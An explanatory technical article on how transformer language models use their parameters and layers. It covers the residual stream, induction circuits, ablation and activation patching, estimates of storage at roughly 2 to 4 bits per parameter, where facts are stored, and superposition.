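# How transformer models allocate representational capacity across layers and parameters

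## What capacity and circuits mean in a transformer

A transformer is a neural network that takes a sequence as input and makes predictions from it. The design dates from 2017, and nearly all large language models use it. A transformer's behavior depends on its parameters, or weights, which are numbers that start out random. Training adjusts them by gradient descent, which repeatedly nudges every parameter in the direction that reduces the prediction error. The designers fix the number of parameters and layers before training, so every fact and procedure the model learns has to fit inside them. Most of the evidence on how models fit them in comes from mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to work out the internal computations of trained networks.

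### The forward pass

The forward pass is the computation that turns a text into a prediction. It begins by splitting the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model that researchers still use as a standard test subject, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, according to Hugging Face's default configuration for it. A table called the embedding matrix holds one vector per token, 768 numbers long in this model. A second table holds one vector for each of up to 1,024 positions. At each position, the model adds the token's vector to the position's vector to get the starting vector.

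Every layer then adds something to that running vector, which Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the residual stream. A layer has two parts, an attention module and an MLP block (short for multi-layer perceptron). Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write layer $\ell$ as

$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell).$$

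Since each step only adds, the vector at the end equals the original embedding plus the output of every part along the way. (The equations leave out layer normalisation, a rescaling step whose effect the neighbouring matrices can mostly absorb.)

Attention heads carry information from one position to another. GPT-2 small has 12 in each layer. A head multiplies the stream at each position by three matrices to get a query, a key and a value, each 64 numbers long in this model. For each position, it takes the dot product of that position's query with its own key and every earlier key. The softmax function turns these scores into weights that sum to one. The head averages the values using those weights, multiplies the result by an output matrix to get back to 768 numbers, and adds it to the stream. Elhage and colleagues point out that the query and key matrices determine where information comes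 from, and the value and output matrices separately determine what moves and in what form it arrives. Heads in the same layer run in parallel, so none of them can use another's output.

An MLP block works on each position by itself:

$$\Delta h = W_2\,\sigma(W_1 h + b_1) + b_2.$$

The matrix $W_1$ expands the 768 numbers to 3,072 hidden units, called neurons. The function $\sigma$ is a nonlinearity (the simplest version replaces negative values with zero), and $W_2$ maps the result back to 768 numbers. Each neuron therefore responds to one direction in the stream and adds its output along another.

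After the last layer, an unembedding matrix converts the final vector into logits, one score for each token in the vocabulary, and a softmax turns these into probabilities. The prediction at each position uses only that position's vector, so any information from earlier in the text must have reached it through an attention head.

### Counting the parameters

Let $d$ be the width of the residual stream. Taken over all the heads of a layer, the query, key, value and output matrices each come to $d \times d$ numbers, so attention costs $4d^2$. The MLP block has $4d$ neurons and two matrices of $d \times 4d$, which costs $8d^2$. A model with $L$ layers thus has about

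$$N = 12\,L\,d^2$$

parameters, the formula that Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) use in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. It leaves out embeddings, biases and normalisation.

In GPT-2 small, $d^2$ is 589,824. Each layer has about 2.4 million attention parameters and 4.7 million MLP parameters, and the 12 layers together have 84.9 million. The token and position tables add 39.4 million, counting the token table once because the model uses it for both embedding and unembedding. The total is 124 million, which matches the figure in Riemenschneider's (2024) lecture slides, *GPT-2 small*. The tables hold nearly a third of the model's parameters, but this share shrinks in bigger models because the tables grow with $d$ and the layers with $Ld^2$.

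The MLP blocks contain two thirds of the parameters outside the embeddings. Early circuit work by Elhage and colleagues studied models with attention only, and they acknowledged that this left out most of a normal transformer's parameters. Newer designs, such as gated MLPs and attention heads that share keys and values, somewhat change the constants 4 (for attention) and 8 (for MLPs).

### Three senses of capacity

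People use the word "capacity" for at least three different quantities.

Storage capacity is the amount of information, in bits, that the weights hold. At 16 bits each, 85 million parameters can hold at most about 1.4 billion bits, or 170 megabytes, however they are trained. How close training comes to this limit has to be measured experimentally.

Representational capacity concerns activations, the numbers the network computes for each input. A feature is a property of the input that the model represents, usually as a direction in activation space, and capacity limits how many features the residual stream can carry at one position. A 768-dimensional stream has only 768 directions at right angles to one another, but superposition lets it carry more features by allowing their directions to overlap slightly. Elhage and colleagues expected heavy demand for this space. They calculated that halfway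 through a 50-layer model, the neurons that have already written to the stream outnumber its dimensions by 100 to one. For the whole of GPT-2 small, the ratio is 48 to one. They also saw hints that some neurons and attention heads free up space by reading information from the stream and adding its negative back in.

Serial capacity is the number of computing steps that can follow one another. One forward pass of GPT-2 small allows 24, an attention step and an MLP step in each layer. Extra neurons in a layer let the model do more side by side, but they don't lengthen the chain. (A model that writes out its reasoning gets a fresh pass for every token it produces, with its earlier output available as input.)

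Changing the shape of the model affects these quantities by different amounts. Doubling the width of GPT-2 small would quadruple the parameters outside the embeddings to 340 million and double the dimensions of the residual stream, without adding steps. Doubling the number of layers instead would increase the parameters to 170 million and the steps to 48, without widening the stream.

Kaplan and colleagues found that average prediction error depends strongly on $N$ and only weakly on shape. A model with 6 layers of width 4,288 came within 3% of the loss of one with 48 layers of width 1,600. Depth could still matter for the few predictions that need a long chain of steps, because an average over ordinary text can hide a large difference on them. Models with extreme proportions or fewer than two layers also did not follow the trend. The standard example of a circuit is a well-understood mechanism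 that needs at least two layers.

### The induction circuit

A circuit is a subgraph of the model's components and connections said to carry out one behaviour. Each component (an attention head or a whole MLP block) adds its output to the residual stream, where it stays, so a component can read from any component in an earlier layer. GPT-2 small has 156 components. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (Chen, Jin and colleagues, 2026) uses a version of its graph with roughly 32,500 connections, and the subgraphs extracted for one task keep about 4% of them. Researchers also draw finer-grained circuits, with neurons or features as the nodes.

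The induction circuit continues a repeated sequence. In the sequence A B C A B, an example from Barez and colleagues, the natural next token is C, because C followed B earlier. Two attention heads in different layers produce this continuation.

The first is a previous-token head. At every position, it attends to the position just before and copies that token's identity into a separate subspace of the current position's stream. After this step, the vector at the third position encodes both that the current token is C and that the token before it was B.

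The induction head is in a later layer. At the fifth position, its query encodes the current token, B. Its keys are computed from the subspace that the previous-token head wrote to, so each key encodes the token before its position. The query for B matches the key at the third position, the only position so far that follows a B. The head attends there, and its value and output matrices copy the token at that position, C, which raises C's logit.

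The induction head must be in a later layer than the head that writes the predecessor information, because its keys need to contain that information and heads in the same layer run simultaneously. A one-layer model can learn cruder tricks, such as raising the probability of any token that has already appeared and plausibly follows the current one, but it can't look up what followed B last time.

Elhage and colleagues tested their account in a two-layer model without MLP blocks, using random tokens repeated three times. Statistics about ordinary text could not help with this input, yet the heads still attended to the right places. The circuit therefore applies a general rule rather than a stored table of common word pairs. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, found heads with the same copying behaviour in much larger models, but had only correlational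 evidence that these heads account for most in-context learning there.

### Ablation, patching and faithfulness

Ablating part of a model means removing its contribution and measuring what gets worse. The simplest way is to set the part's output to zero. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien et al., 2022) got noisy results this way, perhaps because later parts of the model rely on the output's usual average as a constant. It instead replaced the output with its average over a set of similar sentences, which removes whatever varies between the sentences and keeps what they have in common. Ablation also needs a control, since removing any large set of parts does some damage. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) compares each ablation with one of a random set matched in size and in its mix of heads and MLP blocks. Even with a control, a small effect is hard to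 interpret. On the task in *Interpretability in the Wild*, GPT-2 small still performed well after losing any single MLP block other than the first, but failed completely after losing all of those blocks together.

Activation patching runs a model on a clean prompt and on a corrupted one, which differs in a detail that changes the answer, then copies an activation from one run into the other. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) explains that copying a clean activation into the corrupted run tests whether it is sufficient to restore the behaviour, while copying a corrupted activation into the clean run tests whether the original was necessary. In one of its examples, which uses the words "Nobel" and "Peace", the sufficiency test identifies a single neuron. The necessity test also identifies an attention head and the word embeddings, which provide input to the neuron, but restoring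 either alone is not enough. Path patching applies the same operation to one connection, so that only a chosen component receives the altered value.

Faithfulness is how closely a circuit alone reproduces the full model's behaviour on a task, and researchers measure it by ablating everything outside the circuit. Wang and colleagues used sentences that introduce two people, such as Mary and John, and stop just before naming the person John gives something to, so the correct next word is "Mary". GPT-2 small gives the correct name a logit 3.56 higher than the other name on average. When they ablated every attention head outside their 26-head circuit and left the MLP blocks intact, the model kept 87% of that margin. This percentage depends partly on the method. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) list six choices involved in any such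 test, including what value to substitute and whether to ablate whole components or single connections. The seven earlier studies they reviewed had all chosen differently, and small changes in these choices often changed the scores substantially. A high score shows that the circuit can do the task under one particular ablation, but the model may also have other ways of doing it.

### The selection and construction accounts

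A candidate transformation is any input-to-output operation that the weights can carry out, whether or not the model normally uses it. In the selection account, useful transformations are already present, and training, fine-tuning or a prompt selects among them. Gradient descent instead builds new transformations step by step in the construction account.

The selection and construction accounts disagree most sharply about an untrained network. If selection is right, some subset of the random weights should already perform a useful operation, and a search that only switches parts on and off should be able to find it. If construction is right, such a search should find nothing much better than chance, and useful structure should appear only as the weights change. Elhage and colleagues used the eigenvalues of a head's combined value and output matrices as a rough test for copying, where mostly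 positive values mean that attending to a token tends to raise that token's own probability. With random initial weights, the eigenvalues did not tend to be positive. In a trained one-layer model, 10 of 12 heads were clearly copying. This favours construction for copying, though not decisively, because a statistic over a whole head could miss a small copying subspace inside it.

Selection predicts that a pretrained network, which has finished its general training on text but has had no further tuning, contains transformations that normally lie idle and that a prompt or a light intervention can bring into use. Construction predicts that the network contains only transformations that the training data rewarded, so it can't perform a task whose ingredients were missing from the data until its weights change. A prompt changes no weights, so whatever it elicits must already have been in the network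 in some form, though perhaps only as a general procedure. For example, an induction circuit will continue a pattern of made-up words that no training text contained, and it would be odd to say that the model already had a transformation for that particular pattern. Olsson and colleagues note the same ambiguity in the term "metalearning" for what models do with examples in a prompt, because the term implies that the model learns a new ability when it may only be locating one it has.

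Fine-tuning means further training on a narrower set of examples. If it selects among existing circuits, the fine-tuned model should contain the same circuits as the original, with changes mainly in when each one becomes active, and a few examples should be enough to produce the new behaviour. If it constructs new circuits, the new behaviour should depend on components or connections that did nothing comparable in the original. Patching activations between the two models is one way to look for the difference.

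Either account becomes trivial if its terms are too loose. A search with enough freedom in choosing which weights to keep can extract almost any function from a large random network, but then the search is constructing the function. Similarly, gradient descent always starts from existing weights, so even the most thorough construction makes some use of them. A fair test requires deciding in advance how much help a transformation can get before it no longer counts as already present.

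Both accounts can also be true of the same model at different stages. Olsson and colleagues found that induction heads form abruptly early in training, between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens. If gradient descent built the circuit during that period, every later prompt containing a repeated sequence is a case of selection.

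## How much information the parameters can store

Trained transformers store much less information than their weights take up on disk. The two best-known estimates are about 2 bits per parameter for facts and about 3.6 for random strings. At those rates, the 85 million parameters in GPT-2 small's layers hold 21 to 38 megabytes, against the 170 megabytes they occupy at 16 bits each. An 8-billion-parameter model would hold 16 to 29 billion bits, or 2 to 3.6 gigabytes, in weights that fill 16 gigabytes. (This stretches the estimates a long way, since the models behind them had at most half a billion parameters.)

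### Measuring storage in bits

A storage test needs data with an exactly known information content. Ordinary text doesn't qualify, because a model can predict much of it from grammar and general patterns. Researchers therefore generate the data at random. A value drawn uniformly from $n$ options carries $\log_2 n$ bits. If the trained model gives the correct value a probability $p$, someone relying on its predictions would still need $-\log_2 p$ bits to pin the value down. The model has therefore stored

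$$\log_2 n - (-\log_2 p) = \log_2(np)$$

bits. For a birth city drawn from a list of 200, the full amount is 7.6 bits. A model that merely guesses has $p = 1/200$ and has stored nothing, while one that gives the right city a probability of one half has stored 6.6 bits.

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, applied this idea to invented biographies. Each person's attributes, such as birth date, university and employer, carry 47.6 bits in total. The names add information because the model has to learn which of 160 million possible names occur in the data. With 10 million people, this adds 4 bits per person, so the dataset contains 516 million bits. At 2 bits per parameter, a model would need 258 million parameters to store them.

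The tested models had 1 million to 500 million parameters. When every fact appeared 1,000 times in training, the best models stored slightly over 2 bits per parameter, and none exceeded 2.3. With 100 appearances, the maximum fell to about 1 bit per parameter. Rounding the trained weights from 16 bits to 8 lost almost nothing, but rounding to 4 bits cut storage to 0.7 bits per parameter. Mixture-of-experts models, which run only part of the network for each token, stored only 1.3 times less than ordinary models of the same total size, even when they used just 8.8% of their parameters per token.

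When the training data had seven junk tokens for every useful one, models stored a twentieth as much about facts that appeared 100 times as they did without the junk. Putting a special token in front of the useful passages raised that to half.

In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-style models of 100,000 to 20 million parameters on random sequences of 64 tokens, drawn from a vocabulary of 2,048. Each token carried 11 bits and each sequence 704 bits, and no part of a sequence helped to predict the rest. As the dataset grew, the total amount stored rose until it reached a ceiling, which they took as the model's capacity. The ceiling averaged 3.51 bits per parameter for models trained at 16-bit precision and 3.83 at 32-bit, so doubling the number of bits used for each parameter increased capacity by only 9%.

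### Why the estimates differ

Part of the gap may come from training length. A 6.9-million-parameter model in the random-string experiments could hold about 36,000 sequences. Over a million training steps, with 2,048 sequences per step, it would train on each sequence about 57,000 times, compared with 1,000 times for each biography. Short runs understate capacity. In *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, Tan, Du and Feng (2026) trained all the weights of a 2.2-million-parameter model on random strings and measured 3.04 bits per parameter after 16,000 steps and 3.95 after 256,000.

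Training length can't easily explain the whole gap, though. In *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026) trained their models on each fact up to 40,000 times and tuned the training settings extensively. They looked for the narrowest one-layer transformer that could recall every fact in a set. For their largest set, 49,920 facts of 14 bits each (about 700,000 bits), that transformer had about 321,000 parameters, which works out to about 2.2 bits per parameter. Their six largest sets all gave between 2.04 and 2.19 bits per parameter.

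The studies also score storage differently. Allen-Zhu and Li count only names and attribute values, which leaves out any capacity the model uses to learn sentence patterns. Morris and colleagues count every token. Basareh and colleagues require perfect recall, but a model can store more in total when it knows a larger set imperfectly. Tan and colleagues saw this with a small set of trainable weights attached to Qwen2.5-0.5B, an open language model. These weights stored 93% of 1,600 random sequences, or 1.9 bits per trainable parameter, but 54% of 3,200, or 2.2 bits. None of these teams went from one setup to another by changing one factor at a time, so the size of each factor's effect is unknown.

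Neither figure applies to all transformers. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports only 0.78 bits per parameter for its family of small transformers, trained on random labels. A range of 2 to 4 bits is reasonable for well-trained models on pure memorisation, but the second digit of such an estimate is not meaningful for a model trained on ordinary text.

### Facts as keys and values

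An MLP block can store facts as pairs of keys and values. The key of neuron $i$ is its row of $W_1$, written $k_i$, and the value is its column of $W_2$, written $v_i$. Apart from a constant, the block adds

$$\Delta h = \sum_i \sigma(k_i \cdot h + b_i)\, v_i.$$

Suppose the residual stream at one position encodes both "Paris" and "is the capital of". A neuron whose key matches this combination becomes active and adds its value to the stream, which raises the logit for "France". Geva and colleagues proposed this reading of MLP blocks in 2021, and *MLPs are Hebbians* (Garcia, Liu and colleagues, 2026) builds on it.

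Using a separate neuron for each fact would waste most of a model's capacity. A neuron in GPT-2 small has 768 input weights and 768 output weights, and a fact whose answer is one of 50,257 tokens carries at most 15.6 bits. That is about 0.01 bits per parameter, 200 times below the measured rate. Storing more per parameter requires facts to share neurons, which is one reason the neurons used to recall them are hard to interpret individually.

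Sharing works because a matrix can hold many facts added on top of one another. Let $k_j$ now be the vector for a question, of length one, and $v_j$ the vector for its answer. The sum

$$W = \sum_{j=1}^{F} v_j k_j^\top$$

holds $F$ facts. Multiplying it by $k_i$ returns $v_i$ plus some of every other answer, in proportion to how much that answer's key overlaps with $k_i$. The lookup succeeds if the right answer still scores highest. In the MLP that Garcia and colleagues designed, the hidden layer approximately squares these overlaps. Since they are smaller than one, squaring shrinks the interference and leaves room for more facts.

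The basic version of their design needs no gradient descent. Its input matrices are random, and a formula computes the output matrix directly from the facts. They prove that it stores $F$ facts with a number of parameters proportional to $F \log F$ when keys and values are spread evenly in all directions. Choosing one of $F$ answers takes $\log_2 F$ bits, so no design with a fixed number of bits per parameter can have a better growth rate. The proof treats parameters as exact real numbers, and limited precision multiplies the total number of bits by a further logarithmic factor.

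The growth rate matches what trained models achieve, but even the best variant, which also fits the input matrices to the facts, needs 6 to 10 times as many parameters as an MLP trained by gradient descent. The result therefore explains how storage can grow almost in proportion to the number of parameters, but not the figure of 2 bits.

### Storage outside the MLP blocks

Attention layers can store facts too. Garcia and colleagues inserted frozen fact-storing MLPs into one-layer transformers and trained the attention around them. The stricter of their two tests swaps in an MLP holding different facts and checks whether the model gives the new answers without further training. An earlier design, in *Constructing Efficient Fact-Storing MLPs for Transformers* (2025), had already passed this test with over 99% accuracy. The looser test only checks accuracy on the facts used in training. Under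 the looser test, models with the same number of parameters stored 2 to 8 times as many facts, which suggests that the attention layer was memorising some of them. However, the looser test also required only 99% accuracy instead of 100%, which may account for part of the difference.

Other experiments also show that attention layers can store information, though less readily than MLP blocks. Allen-Zhu and Li removed every MLP block from their models and still measured about 2 bits per parameter after 1,000 exposures. After only 100 exposures, removing the blocks cut storage by a factor of more than 1.5. Tan and colleagues tested LoRA adapters, which are small trainable matrices added to the weights of a frozen model. Adapters of about 37,000 parameters stored 3.06 bits per parameter on MLP blocks and 2.03 on attention layers.

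The embedding table is a third possible store. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers*, trained one-layer transformers on 4,096 subjects with up to 16 random facts each. Each subject's vector came to contain the sum of its answers, and a small MLP selected the right one for each question. To check this, they froze the MLP, invented new facts and rewrote only the subject vectors to encode them. The model answered many of the new questions correctly with no retraining, so the MLP worked as a general selector.

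Models with too little room also failed as this account predicts, with 78% to 84% of their errors giving the right subject's answer to a different question. When the researchers instead froze the embeddings at random values, the model had to keep the facts in its other weights and needed a width of 512, rather than 128, to learn all 16 facts per subject.

Basareh and colleagues' largest model is consistent with this, since 99% of its parameters were in the embedding table. But both teams gave every subject its own token. Large language models usually split a name into several tokens, so no single row of the table can hold everything about a person. Some layers would first have to assemble that information in the residual stream.

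### Where facts sit across layers

Allen-Zhu and Li reached 2 bits per parameter with both deep and shallow models, so extra layers seem to add storage in proportion to their parameters. Basareh and colleagues found smaller gains from adding layers to very narrow models, with a width of 8. One of the two curves that fit their results implies that 16 layers hold about six times as many facts as one layer. But they set the same training limit for every depth, and the deeper models needed more of it to converge, so longer training might bring the two studies' results closer together.

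Causal tracing, a form of activation patching, is a common way to locate a particular fact in a pretrained model. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which a model completes "The Space Needle is in the city of" with "Seattle" at a probability of 92%. Adding random noise to the embeddings of "The Space Needle" cuts this to 0.1%. The experimenter then restores the original MLP outputs in a few neighbouring layers and measures how much of the probability comes back.

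Meng and colleagues introduced causal tracing in 2022 and used its average results to choose a layer for editing. Their editing technique, ROME, replaces a fact by making a small change to one MLP block's output matrix. If tracing finds where a fact is stored, edits should work best in the layers that show the strongest effect in tracing.

Hase and colleagues tested whether tracing effects predict edit success, using 652 facts in GPT-J, a 28-layer model with 6 billion parameters. At layer 6, where ROME normally edits this model, the correlation between the two was −0.13, and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in edit success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%. In a version of the editing task designed to resemble tracing, the two measures were related, but the choice of layer still predicted edit success much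 better than tracing did.

One weakness of the test is that ROME nearly always succeeded, which left little variation for tracing to explain. Its average score was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every other layer tested except the last. But success at nearly every layer is also evidence against treating a successful edit as proof of where a fact is stored. Every block adds to the same residual stream, so a strong enough new contribution can probably outweigh the old answer wherever that answer came from.

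More recent work suggests that the mismatch depends on the model. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) examines models that fill in hidden tokens instead of writing from left to right. In LLaDA, tracing and editing success rose and fell together across layers, with a rank correlation of 0.98. In Dream, the correlation was only 0.33, because edits kept working in later layers where tracing found little. Two other localisation methods agreed closely with tracing in both models, so a faulty tracing method is unlikely to explain the mismatch in Dream.

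Reading facts out of the residual stream gives another profile across layers. Ravfogel and colleagues fitted linear maps that predict a subject's attributes from its vector at each layer of five pretrained models. The maps worked best about 50 to 80% of the way through the layers. The information is easiest to read there, but much earlier layers may have supplied it, and the experiment doesn't establish that the model uses it in this form.

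Editing facts is much easier when a model is designed to store them all in one MLP. Garcia and colleagues built a one-layer transformer around an MLP holding 16,384 pairs of books and authors. They changed 10% of the pairs by training a replacement MLP and swapping it in. The swap scored 0.999, and the best conventional editing method scored 0.550, on a scale from 0 to 1 that combines accuracy on changed facts, rephrased questions and unchanged facts. Swapping requires a complete list of the facts the MLP should store, which nobody has for a pretrained language model.

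### Stored data and procedures

The number of bits a model stores is a poor measure of how many procedures it contains. For example, a table of the sums of all pairs of whole numbers from 0 to 999 would have a million entries of about 11 bits each, filling 5.5 million parameters at 2 bits per parameter. A circuit that adds digit by digit and carries could give the same answers with far fewer parameters. A random-string test can't detect such a circuit, because random strings have no rule to find.

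Rules in the data also change how much a model needs to store. Basareh and colleagues trained models on symmetric relations, such as "is a sibling of", where each fact implies its reverse. These datasets fitted into narrower models than unstructured datasets of the same size, but only with thorough tuning. When the researchers tuned just the learning rate and batch size, the structured facts needed as much width as the unstructured ones. Morris and colleagues saw a related shift on real text. Models memorised individual passages until their capacity was full, then stored less about each passage as they learned general patterns.

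A model stores procedures and facts in the same parameters. *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality* (2026) argues that structured knowledge crowds out arbitrary facts, leaving them space orders of magnitude below the raw parameter count. The argument is theoretical and not supported by a measurement, but it is a good reason to treat 2 gigabytes as an optimistic figure for the facts in an 8-billion-parameter model.

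High storage is also poor evidence for the selection account. Tan and colleagues attached the same adapter to a pretrained model and to a frozen one with random weights. The random model at first supported only 0.71 bits per trainable parameter, compared with 2.80 for the pretrained one, because its logits were too small to give any token a probability above about 2%. Adding one trainable number to rescale the logits raised this to 3.23 bits for the random model and 2.96 for the pretrained one. Memorising arbitrary strings therefore did not require any of the features or circuits learned in pretraining.

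## How many features and computations fit in a layer

Superposition lets the residual stream carry more features than it has dimensions. In principle, the 768 dimensions of GPT-2 small could store millions of features. Computing new features from the stored ones takes much more capacity than storing them, and the evidence that training produces such computation comes mostly from networks with a few dozen neurons.

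### Why overlapping directions work

A space of $d$ dimensions has room for vastly more than $d$ directions that are nearly at right angles to one another. The cosine between two random directions is typically about $1/\sqrt{d}$ in size, or 0.036 for 768 dimensions. The chance that it exceeds a tolerance $\varepsilon$ is at most $2e^{-\varepsilon^2 d/2}$. Since $n$ directions form about $n^2/2$ pairs, a set with no pair above the tolerance must exist whenever

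$$n < e^{\varepsilon^2 d/4}.$$

With a tolerance of 0.3, this guarantees room for about 32 million directions in 768 dimensions. Doubling the width squares that number.

Features with overlapping directions interfere with each other. To read a feature, a later layer takes the dot product of the vector with that feature's direction, which also picks up a little of every other active feature. If $k$ features of size one are active and their directions are random in $d$ dimensions, this interference is typically about $\sqrt{k/d}$. In 768 dimensions that is 0.11 for 10 active features and 0.36 for 100, and with several hundred the feature could not be read reliably. Superposition therefore depends on sparsity, meaning that each feature is absent from most inputs. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) argues that many features of language are sparse, since most tokens,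 for example, don't refer to Martin Luther King.

A nonlinearity can remove some of the interference. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a minimal example of two features stored in one dimension. One feature adds 1 to a number and the other subtracts 1. The ReLU function, which replaces negative values with zero, recovers one feature from the number and the other from its negative. This fails only when both features are present and cancel out. If each is present 1% of the time, independently, that happens on one input in 10,000. A model that stored one feature and always output zero for the other would be wrong on one input in 100. A linear readout explains at most half of each feature's variance, however rare the features are.

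Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*, proved how many features can be active at once if a ReLU readout has to identify exactly which ones they are. For $n$ features in $d$ dimensions, well-spread directions allow on the order of $d/\log n$ active features when features switch on at random. If the readout has to work for every possible combination, the number falls to the order of $\sqrt{d/\log n}$ for random directions. With 32 million features in 768 dimensions, ignoring constant factors, these formulas give about 44 active features in the typical case and 7 in the worst case.

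Polysemanticity, where one neuron responds to several unrelated features, can occur without superposition, where feature directions overlap. If the feature directions are perpendicular to each other but rotated relative to the neurons, every neuron can respond to several features without any overlap between directions. A polysemantic neuron is therefore weak evidence of superposition, and researchers disagree about how common such neurons are in language models.

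### What a small model stores

Elhage and colleagues tested these ideas by training a small network to squeeze $n$ features through $d$ dimensions and reconstruct them:

$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top h + b).$$

Each feature $x_i$ is zero with probability $S$, the sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. Column $W_i$ of the matrix is the direction that represents feature $i$ in the network. Training minimises the squared reconstruction errors, each multiplied by an importance $I_i$ that the experimenters choose.

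The loss formula explains when sharing pays. If feature $i$ alone is active, with value 1, the loss is

$$I_i\big(1-\mathrm{ReLU}(\lVert W_i\rVert^2+b_i)\big)^2+\sum_{j\neq i} I_j\,\mathrm{ReLU}(W_j\cdot W_i+b_j)^2.$$

The left-hand term shrinks when the network stores the feature. The sum penalizes interference with other features. With the ReLU, negative overlaps add nothing to the loss, and a slightly negative bias $b_j$ cancels small positive ones. Without the ReLU, every overlap adds to the loss, and the network never does better by storing more than $d$ features. Interference adds up when several features are active together, which happens less often as sparsity rises.

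In one experiment, a network had 5 dimensions to represent 20 features, each 0.7 times as important as the one before. When the features were dense, it stored the five most important and ignored the rest. As the features became sparser, the less important ones began to share dimensions, at first in pairs pointing in opposite directions, and eventually all the features shared dimensions. A smaller network with five features and two dimensions stored two features when they were dense, four at 80% sparsity (as two opposite pairs), and all five at 90% (as a pentagon).

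A feature's importance also affects how a network stores it. Elhage and colleagues gave a network two features and one dimension, and varied one feature's importance from a tenth to ten times that of the other. Depending on importance and sparsity, the network ignored the varied feature, stored it opposite the other or gave it the whole dimension. The best solution jumped abruptly between these outcomes. When features were correlated, networks tended to use perpendicular directions for features that occur together and opposite directions for features that never do.

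As superposition formed, these networks' vulnerability to adversarial attacks more than tripled, because an attacker can exploit the interference between features by making small changes to the input.

Basu Roy Chowdhury and Weiner (2026), in *Effects of sparsity and superposition on loss in simple autoencoders*, have since proved upper and lower bounds on the reconstruction error of similar networks. The bounds support some of these findings and are tight when features are very sparse. The neat geometry may not carry over to language models, though. Elhage and colleagues thought it was probably due at least in part to their particular setup.

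### Dividing up the dimensions

Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, measure how much of a dimension each feature gets. They define the capacity of feature $i$ as

$$C_i = \frac{\lVert W_i\rVert^4}{\lVert W_i\rVert^4+\sum_{j\neq i}(W_i\cdot W_j)^2}.$$

Here $\lVert W_i\rVert$ is the length of the feature's vector, and the sum covers its overlaps with all the other features. A feature at right angles to all the others has a capacity of 1. Overlap increases the denominator and lowers the capacity. A feature that the network doesn't represent has a capacity of 0.

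Take three vectors of length one in a plane, 120 degrees apart. Each has a dot product of 1 with itself and −1/2 with each of the others, so

$$C_i = \frac{1}{1+\tfrac14+\tfrac14} = \frac23.$$

The three capacities add up to 2, the number of dimensions. Less even arrangements waste some of the space. With two perpendicular vectors and a third halfway between them, the capacities are 2/3, 2/3 and 1/2, which add up to only 1.83.

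The sum of the $C_i$ can't exceed the number of dimensions, $d$. If we put the dot products between features in a table with one row and one column per feature, $C_i$ is the squared cosine between row $i$ and the $i$-th coordinate unit vector. The rows lie in a subspace of at most $d$ dimensions, so this squared cosine can't exceed the squared length of the unit vector's projection onto that subspace. Over all the unit vectors, these squared lengths sum to the dimension of the subspace, which is at most $d$.

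This limit applies to the features' shares of the dimensions, not the number of features. Thirty-two million features in 768 dimensions would get an average of 0.000024 of a dimension each. Whether such a small share is enough depends on how many features are active at once and how the network reads them, and the formula includes neither.

Scherlis and colleagues also worked out how best to divide the dimensions of a small model that adds up the squares of its inputs, which vary in importance. Each feature should get capacity until adding a little more would reduce the loss no further than adding it to another feature would. The most important features therefore get a whole dimension each, the least important get none, and those in between share dimensions.

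How many features share dimensions depends on their kurtosis, the average fourth power of a feature's value after rescaling it to have a mean of zero and a variance of one. Sharing only helps when kurtosis is above 3. For a feature that is present with probability $p$ and then takes a uniform random value centred on zero, kurtosis is $1.8/p$, so features present more than 60% of the time should never share. When features are present 30% of the time, the most important feature that shares can be up to 2.5 times as important as the least important one. When they are present 1% of the time, the ratio is about 90. These thresholds are specific to the squaring task, but sparsity also widened the range of sharing when Scherlis and colleagues trained versions with other nonlinearities.

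### Computing with shared neurons

Storing a feature only requires that later layers can read it back. Computing a new feature, such as "this text is in French and mentions a dog", from existing ones requires a nonlinearity, and the obvious design uses one neuron for each new feature. *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation* (2025) defines a layer as computing in superposition if it produces more features than it has neurons.

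The main mathematical results prove that suitable weights exist, but not that training finds them. *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) considers a layer that receives $n$ yes-or-no features and has to compute the AND of every pair. A neuron can compute one AND as $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2-1)$, which is 1 only if both inputs are 1. With 1,000 features, using one neuron per pair would require 499,500 neurons.

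In the shared design, each neuron reads a random subset of the features and becomes active when at least two of them are present. To find the AND of a pair, a linear readout averages the neurons that read both features. Other features sometimes activate these neurons too, but if only a few features are present at a time, the average stays within a small error $\varepsilon$ of the right answer. The number of neurons required grows only as $\log^8 n/\varepsilon^2$, or roughly as $\sqrt{n}/\varepsilon^2$ if the inputs are also in superposition.

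These growth rates look better than they are at realistic sizes. For a million features, Shi and colleagues put $\log_2^8 n$ at about 25 billion, compared with 500 billion pairs. An error of 0.1 multiplies the 25 billion by 100, which makes the shared design larger than the obvious one. (This ignores constant factors, and a more careful analysis might give a better figure.)

Errors also build up when one such layer feeds another. Hänni and colleagues therefore alternate computing layers with error-correction layers, which push slightly wrong values back towards 0 or 1. Up to logarithmic factors, a deep network with $w$ neurons per layer can then emulate a logical circuit $w^{1.5}$ features wide on nearly all sparse inputs.

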